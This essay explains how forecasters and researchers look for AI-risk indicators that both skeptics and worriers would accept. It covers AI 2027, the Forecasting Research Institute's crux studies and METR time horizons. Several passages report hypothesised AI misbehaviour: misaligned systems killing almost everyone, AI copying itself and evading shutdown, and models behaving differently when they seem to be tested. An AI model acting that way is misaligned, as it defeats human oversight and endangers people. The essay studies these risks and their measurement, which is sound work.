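# Choosing AI risk indicators that skeptics and worriers would both accept as meaningful

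## The dispute over AI risk and what a shared indicator must do

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, at the extreme the death of most people or a permanent loss of human control over events. To judge how likely such a catastrophe is, people look for indicators, which are quantities or events they can observe now and treat as evidence about what might happen later. The most familiar indicators are scores on tests of AI ability. Others include counts of accidents and crimes, employment statistics, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

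Worriers think an AI catastrophe this century has a substantial probability. Skeptics think one is very unlikely, or expect AI's effects to come gradually enough for people to manage them. Both labels describe opinions about danger, and a skeptic may well expect AI to become far more capable. The two groups can therefore agree on an indicator's measured value and still disagree about what it means for risk.

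### Two accounts of what comes next

Two texts from April 2025 have framed much of the argument since. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which still allows for large effects. They expect the transformation to take decades because it depends on three processes, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products. Then people and organizations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them, which is usually the slow part. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

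*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents the opposing view as a month-by-month scenario. A fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI systems that are good at AI research. *AI 2027* tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run, but it covers only better algorithms, which *AI 2027* estimates are about half of all AI progress, and excludes gains from additional computing power. Better AI raises the multiplier, and a higher multiplier produces better AI sooner. During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks.

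The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing with systems whose goals differ from what its developers intended, and those systems kill almost everyone by 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and fixes their goals. Eli Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he and his co-authors had also tried to write a good ending for a world where a delay of two or three months was not enough, but had trouble making it seem realistic.

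The year in the title was the authors' most likely date. Their median was somewhat later, and they thought the crucial stretch could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. In December 2025, the new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote on November 10, 2026 that they all now expect an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The largest reason was an outside estimate of how much AI is already accelerating research at one company.

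On the same day, the other camp restated its position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress toward self-improving AI. They still hold that the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace for society. In a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) had said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, makes future impacts look unlike past ones.

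Narayanan and Kapoor dislike the name "AI skeptics", and they have a point, since they expect change on the scale of the industrial revolution. They are skeptical only about catastrophe, because they expect the effects to be gradual and manageable. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, from the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes the debate as being about how long AI will take to have widespread consequences and whether those consequences will include a superintelligent system with a disastrous agenda of its own. Neither question is about how well AI performs on tests today. The two sides found a fair amount to agree on in a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

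It is harder to say what would change either side's mind, and few people have asked an opponent directly. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked Narayanan which observations would change his view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, their published conversation from April 2025. He named some and accepted others that Cotra proposed. Most concerned events outside benchmark tests, such as agents coping with ordinary errands or AI companies handing decisions to their own systems.

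### Capability, use and consequence

Indicators have to look outside the test suite because three things must happen before AI does anyone harm or good. A system must have a capability, a person or the system itself must use it on something real, and that use must have a consequence that the surrounding world does not block or absorb. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give a mild example. Language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, early users build simple apps with it, and highly personalized software may follow once habits have adapted. Testing the model does not show whether the editor is useful, let alone whether personalized software will follow.

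In medicine, people can agree on the first link and still disagree about the third. Suppose everyone accepts that AI can find promising drugs much faster than chemists can. One person concludes that it will soon cure most diseases. Another answers that clinical trials take years, so faster discovery only lengthens the queue of drugs waiting to be tested. No benchmark result would settle which of them is right. Kapoor and colleagues use this case to argue that the analysis should start with the bottleneck, because institutions can change how they test drugs.

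Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, base their position on the many steps between a laboratory result and a disaster. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many places to intervene along the way. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

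Worriers accept that the chain is long for most uses, but they object that one use may bypass nearly all of it. An AI company that applies its systems to its own research needs no customers and no new regulations. Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes the result in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* as a data center full of superintelligences in a world that has otherwise not changed. Cotra adds that replacing every last worker takes a long time because the most cautious hospital or law firm sets the pace, but one reckless user, unrestrained by regulation or professional habit, is enough to cause the first disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design, so they do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence.

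This makes it hard to settle the dispute with adoption figures. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption in the economy, and Alexander's picture implies roughly the same for the period before the data center fills up. A skeptic can therefore take slow adoption as confirmation, while a worrier sees it as irrelevant to the danger.

Disagreement can start even earlier, at the first link. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist, gave an example in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025). The evaluation organization METR had charted how long a task AI systems could complete, measured in human working time, and found that this length doubled about every seven months. Nobody in Toner's account disputed the measurements, but some people extrapolated the trend to month-long tasks by 2030, while others concluded that they could learn little from the chart because it only required systems to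 succeed half the time, on self-contained software and reasoning problems.

### How one piece of evidence moves two people

Even if both sides accept an indicator and agree on what it means, their opinions need not converge. The likelihood ratio shows why, where the ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation favors neither hypothesis, and the further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

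A worrier might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic at 0.1%, close to the 20% and 0.12% that the Forecasting Research Institute recorded for two such groups. The two might still agree that some future event has a 50% chance of happening if catastrophe is on the way and a 5% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio would then be 50 divided by 5, or 10.

To update by Bayes' rule, each person converts their probability into odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio, and converts back. The worrier's odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the event happens, they rise to 2.5, a probability of about 71%. The skeptic's odds rise from about 0.001 to about 0.01, a probability of about 1%. Both people's odds have risen tenfold, and neither person has made a mistake, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

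If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 50% divided by 95%, or roughly 0.53. The worrier's estimate drops to about 11.6% and the skeptic's to about 0.05%, so the gap narrows to less than 12 points, almost entirely because the worrier's estimate fell. Both expect this outcome, since on these numbers the worrier gives the event a 14% chance and the skeptic gives it 5%.

More evidence of the same strength widens the gap between the two at first but eventually brings them together. The table assumes a series of such events, each with a ratio of 10 and independent of the others once we know whether catastrophe is coming.

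| Events observed | Worrier | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 71.4% | 1.0% | 70.4 |
| 2 | 96.2% | 9.1% | 87.1 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 50.0% | 49.6 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 90.9% | 9.0 |

Treating the warnings as independent is a strong assumption, because three impressive test results from the same model are closer to one warning than to three. There also may not be four separate warnings this strong before the outcome occurs.

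The two people in the example also agree on the likelihood ratio, which real disputants often do not. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay and told the new readers that they had misunderstood it. Its thesis concerns the speed of AI's impacts, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept it. In effect, they assign such news a likelihood ratio of about 1, but a worrier whose forecast starts from the speed of AI research cannot do the same.

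### Six criteria for a shared indicator

A good indicator for this dispute has to be observable, hard to dispute, diagnostic, early, hard to game and tied to a decision. These criteria conflict, so a candidate that does well on one will often do badly on another.

Indicators can be hard to observe. Cotra most wants to know how AI companies use their systems internally, but outsiders see only what the companies choose to disclose or the law requires them to. Public quantities can be hard to establish too. Narayanan and Kapoor say they disagree with *AI 2027* even about things that are already happening, such as how fast AI is spreading.

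An indicator is hard to dispute if both sides can agree beforehand on what would count and then accept the result. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does badly by this standard. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would know whether someone had built it, even afterwards. Forecasters usually respond by writing narrow yes-or-no questions with exact rules. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan objected that such questions can become too narrow to bear on anything important. He proposed gathering a set of indicators for each worldview and letting people judge the fit. This keeps the indicators relevant, but it relies on judgments that the two sides can dispute.

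An observation is diagnostic only if both sides consider it clearly more probable under one view than under the other, so that its likelihood ratio is far from 1. This standard is hard to meet with adoption figures and many capability scores.

A catastrophe would be the most diagnostic event, but it would come too late to be useful, so an indicator has to give earlier warning. How much earlier depends on how fast AI changes, which is itself disputed. If change takes decades, a yearly statistic gives plenty of warning. In *AI 2027*, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, and a yearly statistic might appear only once in that time. Choosing an indicator that satisfies only people who expect slow change would assume that they are right.

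Gaming a measure means deliberately improving it without improving what it stands for. Companies have commercial reasons to do this, and AI systems may do something similar. Toner notes that some already remark that they seem to be in a test and may behave differently as a result. A measure can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. Cotra cites a proposal by the writer Steve Newman to track the share of live software issues on the code-hosting site GitHub that AI resolves. Once AI can handle one type of issue, people hand it all issues of that type, and the ones left over are those it cannot do. The share could then stay flat while AI's ability grew.

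The last criterion is that a reading should change what somebody does. Narayanan told Cotra that people who call for intervention ought to offer a continuous measure "tied to the real world rather than abstract notions of capability", and that without one they are asking for costly preparation against something that might arrive without warning. Cotra worries that the measure may barely move until very late. The two camps also favor different actions. Lifland and colleagues want to pause, or at least greatly slow, the development of the most advanced systems, while Kapoor and colleagues put resilience first, meaning defenses that hold up whatever AI turns out to do.

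Still, people can agree on an action even when their probability estimates are far apart. Suppose the worrier and the skeptic in the worked example both think a safety rule is worth adopting once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.5%. Before the event, only the worrier supports the rule. Afterwards the skeptic, whose estimate is now 1%, supports it too, although the gap between their estimates has more than tripled.

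## An eight-week search for indicators by skeptics and worriers

The two people in the worked example already agreed on an indicator. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 skeptics and 11 worriers to spend eight weeks looking for one together. They sought events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported the results for the institute, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

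The project grew out of the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on various threats to humanity argued with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate near-term predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments, so for the follow-up the institute chose fewer people and gave them moderators, more time and a shared task.

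Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worriers were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The institute found the worriers partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median worrier for 31. The two camps debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. On each call, both had to summarize the other's view and then propose cruxes. In a closing survey, both camps summarized the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result.

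Hardly anyone changed their mind. The median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though the skeptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The median worrier's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Six worriers lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the political attention AI was getting after OpenAI released GPT-4. Adversarial collaborations, which are joint projects between opponents, seldom clearly change participants' minds in other fields either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their own collaborations had shifted anyone's beliefs, and about 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

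They were forecasting an extreme event. An "existential catastrophe" meant that AI caused either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years, with the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count if the survivors rebuilt. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% for worriers and 1% for skeptics. The ratio between the two medians was much smaller on that question, but the gap in percentage points was larger, so the strict definition explains only part of the dispute.

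### How the study scored a question

The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 33 yes-or-no questions, on which each forecaster spent about ten minutes, and selected four questions for about an hour's work each. Forecasters estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The staff could then calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, because the two estimates, weighted by the chances of yes and no, must average to the forecaster's original estimate.

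Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with two imaginary people, a worrier who starts at 25% and a skeptic who starts at 1%. Each has a crux with a 20% chance of happening, though not necessarily the same one. The worrier would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The skeptic would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and drop to 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, each person's two possible forecasts average to the starting one, as they should. The worrier's average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0, and the skeptic's is 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.00.

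Value of information, or VOI, measures how much a question like this matters to one person. Call the person's estimate p before the answer and q after it. The size of the change is

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

with logarithms to base 10. Statisticians know this as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability estimate is from another. VOI is the average size of the change over the two possible answers, weighted by the chance that the person gives to each. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many participants were moving around at the bottom of the scale, where they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

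Under this weighting, a shocking event scores low if the forecaster considers it almost impossible. The median skeptic would raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% after two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. But that skeptic saw only about a 0.25% chance of such incidents by 2030, so the question had little expected value.

The maximum VOI depends on how uncertain the person is to begin with. The most informative question possible is whether the catastrophe itself will happen, since the answer would move the person's estimate to 0% or 100%. That question has a VOI of 0.244 for someone at 25%, but only 0.024 for someone at 1%. The institute therefore also reports each VOI as a "percent of maximum". In the illustration, the worrier's crux has a VOI of 0.0127, about 5.2% of the maximum, and the skeptic's has a VOI of 0.0023, about 9.5%. These are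 close to the real participants' results, in which the median worrier's single best question reached 5.29% of the maximum and the median skeptic's reached 9.53%.

Value of discrimination, or VOD, applies the same approach to a pair of people. It is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. To measure disagreement between estimates a and b, the institute adds the divergence of a from b to the divergence of b from a, which simplifies to (a − b) multiplied by the log odds of a minus the log odds of b. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive, because the answer should bring the two people closer together, and divergent if its VOD is negative. For VOD, the percent of maximum is the share of the present disagreement that the answer would remove on average.

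### What each camp wanted to know

The table gives the median forecasts for some of the questions, all of which resolve by 2030, and the median percent of maximum VOI for each camp.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worriers | Chance: skeptics | VOI: worriers | VOI: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
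| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| AI passes a set test of coding ability | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
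| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each camp's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worriers would learn a lot if alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, changed theirs. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants assumed something persuasive must have happened if people whose judgment they trust had moved by 2030, rather than planning to copy their peers. Peer opinion is easy to observe, but it is an awkward indicator because it does not identify the persuasive event and the other camp may dismiss it.

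Beyond their peers' opinions, the worriers mostly wanted to know about alignment. The skeptics wanted to know whether lethal technology was advancing and whether AI systems had sought power in ways that did harm. These preferences follow from each group's arguments. Many skeptics doubted that anything could kill everyone by 2100, so a technology capable of it would bear directly on that doubt. Worriers tended to assume that AI would become dangerously capable and to be unsure whether anyone could make it safe. If experts chosen by the worriers accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, the median worrier's forecast would fall to 2% and the median skeptic's would not change.

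Economic growth is a standard topic in arguments about AI, but more than half of the participants in each camp thought the growth question had no relevance to risk. Many did not connect growth with catastrophe, and some pointed out that the US had grown by 4% a year before, for example in the late 1990s. The testing requirement also failed as an indicator, which was more surprising. The worriers thought it very likely and the skeptics very unlikely, so one camp was going to be badly wrong, but neither expected the outcome to change its view of the danger.

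Most questions about general capability were also weak. The two camps gave nearly the same odds on the coding test, and a pass would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate at all. Questions about robotics and about AI solving new mathematics problems also had no value for the median skeptic, and had less than half a percent of the maximum value for the median worrier.

However, a zero in the table may reflect poor wording. Both camps cared about "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off. But a question on whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it scored zero in both camps. One worrier thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce, and another thought the answer would depend entirely on who was judging.

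A much larger economic change did matter to the worriers. The institute asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, and for worriers this question had a higher VOI than any question resolving by 2030. The median worrier gave such growth a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and every skeptic gave it a lower chance than every worrier. Participants disagreed about whether it would be a good or bad sign. Of the 22, ten would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change. Some reasoned that AI must be under control if the economy was growing that fast, and others that AI powerful enough to cause such growth would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. The question was divergent, so on average the camps would be further apart after learning the answer.

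### The best convergent crux

The question about AI copying itself and evading shutdown would bring the camps closest together. It was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a worrier, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with the median pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a worrier they call Yael.

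| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after yes | Risk after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (worrier) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael now disagree by 22.7 percentage points. If the answer were yes, they would disagree by about 30.3 points, and if it were no, by 19.2. To average the two outcomes, the institute combined their probabilities of a yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.17%. By the institute's logarithmic measure, the answer would remove 5.35% of their disagreement on average. The study's headline figure applies that percentage to the original gap, reducing it from 22.7 points to 21.48. Averaging the gaps directly gives about 21.67 points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

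The expected narrowing also depends on whose forecast of the event is right. If Yael's 31.5% is the correct chance of a yes, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is correct, it is 20.9. This is because people with consistent beliefs cannot expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. If two people give an event the same probability, learning whether it happened may narrow or widen the gap between them, but the average gap in percentage points will not change, provided the worrier remains the more worried of the two. To expect the gap to narrow, they need an event whose likelihood they dispute and whose meaning they agree on. The coding test did not meet the first condition, and the testing requirement did not meet the second.

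Most of the expected narrowing would come from the event not happening, in which case the median worrier would go from 25% to 22.78%. If it did happen, the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave the event only a 1% chance. Even with a better indicator, someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever learning something that raises the estimate to 1%. Otherwise the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood, would be above 0.1%.

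The largest divergent crux was the opinion of the alignment researchers, the worriers' favorite indicator. In the median pair, a worrier at 30% would drop to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to almost 34% if they didn't, while the skeptic's forecast would stay the same in either case. Both expected the researchers not to become less worried, so their disagreement would probably grow. The study's estimate of the expected increase was 10.33%.

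These numbers come from 22 people, and the institute could not reliably rank many of the questions. The worriers in particular came from a narrow group. They were recommended by the funder's staff or found in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Another group of worriers might have produced different cruxes. The individual forecasts and the code are public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* package.

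The conditional forecasts are even less reliable. When worriers had an hour instead of ten minutes for the question about AI killing large numbers of people, the effect changed direction. The median estimate of catastrophe after such killings was 37% in the quick version, well above the starting point, and 17% in the longer one. One worrier gave 90% and another 6%. People also seem to misjudge what will change their estimates. Worriers often said that particular policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered those estimates because politicians had started to pay attention.

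Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, suggested another problem, which would affect any indicator that depends on a written rule. If asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a worrier may imagine a system fighting off a government, while a skeptic may imagine a harmless incident that only technically satisfies the rule. They would then report different updates even if they would respond identically to the same event. The study also asked about one crux at a time, so it didn't measure how far the camps would converge if several surprising things happened together.

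### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

The long-term forecasts help explain why capability questions did so badly. Both camps expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% among worriers. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the worriers' was 2045. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

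Skeptics attributed those four centuries to familiar obstacles. They thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, that AI might run short of useful training data, and that people might choose not to use what they had built. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, and the median worrier gave 4%. A test that showed AI passing the 95% mark would therefore confirm what both camps already expected without resolving their main disagreement.

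The camps disagreed less over a longer period than in their headline numbers. The institute asked about a broader group of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The median worrier put the chance of at least one of these happening in the next thousand years at 40%, and the median skeptic put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists this among the study's more thought-provoking conclusions. The worriers placed most of their probability, 35%, before 2100, compared with 7.6% for the skeptics. For the years from 2200 to 3023, the skeptics gave 20% and the worriers 1%.

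Part of the dispute is therefore about timing. An indicator that resolves by 2030 can provide only limited evidence about the 2200s, but it could provide more about the worriers' timetable. If AI is going to take over around 2045, as some worriers expect, important warning signs should appear within years, and each year without them should lower those worriers' estimates. A decade without warning signs would give much less evidence to skeptics who expect the danger centuries later.

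### Questions drawn from interviews with experts

The modest result might mean that the participants had missed the best questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another way the institute tried to find them, between May 2022 and October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100. Then they usually described a path toward that outcome, naming an event that might happen by around 2030 and would raise their estimate, then a later event that would raise it further, and so on. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, given any earlier events on the path. The institute offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions.

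Staff turned the interviews into 75 questions with exact rules. Eight superforecasters, all skeptical about extinction from AI, spent about a minute on each. The institute used their answers, along with ratings from people standing in for the experts, to shorten the list. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They also rated ten popular questions from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

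Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular questions. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual, which averaged 6.34% of the maximum VOI. The best popular question, about success in aligning superhuman AI, reached 0.28%, and a well-known bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test reached 0.27%.

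The factor of nine partly reflects how uninformative the popular questions were. Forecasting sites do not choose questions for what they reveal about extinction, and people often follow a question because the event interests them. The superforecasters who gave the final ratings had also helped select the interview questions, which gave those questions an advantage. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions did eleven times as well on average, but there were too few raters for the difference to be statistically significant.

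Of McCaslin and colleagues' questions for 2030, the same one ranked first with both the skeptical superforecasters and a group of eleven worried experts. The question was whether AI systems somewhere will shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year or by preventing 5% of its adults from voting in a national election. Such an event would multiply the superforecasters' estimated probability of extinction by 13.4 on average, and the experts' by 1.9. Applied to the groups' average starting estimates, these factors would raise the superforecasters' from 0.25% to about 3.4% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 32%. Both groups would have learned something important, but the gap between them would have grown by about 12 percentage points.

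The ranking depends heavily on a few people. One strongly positive rating pushed the question up the list, and every question had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it. Only four to six experts answered each one. Much as in the 2023 collaboration, superforecasters were more interested in concrete harms, and experts in advanced capabilities and alignment. But the second study only weakly confirms the first, because all eight superforecasters had taken part in both and the worried experts came from the same list of candidates.

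The way the institute found its experts also limits the conclusions. It started with recommendations from its funders and its own network, then asked for further names. Of the 21 experts it interviewed, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. Because all the raters were either skeptical superforecasters or worried experts, neither study can separate the effect of being skeptical from that of being a superforecaster.

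### Accuracy and opinion since the tournament

Most of the cruxes will not resolve until 2030, but 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved by mid-2025. If one side had predicted the near future much better, that might be a reason to trust its view of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 169 participants' forecasts with the outcomes and found that superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate overall. The median AI expert had put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster had, so at the group level, accuracy was not related to views on risk.

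That is limited evidence about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the resolved questions also covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, and many of the domain experts worked on those subjects. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress on at least one AI question. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but a better forecast about a mathematics contest is weak evidence about which group is right about extinction.

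The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved from one-off studies to regular surveys. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in November 2025, is due to run for three years, with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the monthly surveys cover what these groups believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. In the first results, published in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast they would come. Later rounds, reported in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, included forecasts about AI research and development.

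One of the panel's early questions shows that a survey can go wrong even when nobody disputes the answers. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists to choose among them. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a critic objected that panelists could not reject all three. The institute also misreported the answers at first. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would judge progress in 2030, but the institute presented their predictions as their own probabilities for each scenario. It corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

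Repeating questions shows who is changing their mind. In June 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* returned for the first time to a question from its opening round in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. A large change in the superforecasters' forecasts would be close to what the skeptics of 2023 called their most informative crux. For the median worrier of 2023, the same news had less than half a percent of the maximum possible information value.

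## Capability scores and why each side can explain them away

The 2023 forecasters learned almost nothing about risk from questions about capability, but researchers measure capability more often and more precisely than other indicators. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with rules for grading the answers. They run an AI system on each task, often several times, and report the share it gets right. Others can repeat the measurement, so skeptics and worriers seldom argue about the score.

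However, the percentage means little outside its own test. A rise from 60% to 70% may reflect a small improvement or a large one, depending on which tasks the designers chose. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed a unit that is easier to grasp, the 50% time horizon. This is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

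### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has collected over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. For most of them, it paid experienced professionals to try the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded, using the geometric mean. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

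chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β describes how steeply that chance falls as t increases. To get the horizon for another success rate p, METR (2026) uses h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which at 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a three-hour horizon at 80%. If β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only 45 minutes.

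The hours measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR estimates the error by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained few tasks long enough to make the model fail, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a human instead of measuring it.

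In May 2026, METR warned that its suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. On November 20, it published a revised suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

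METR's intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because they treat the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis, found that a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

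A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

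### A forecast that both sides made

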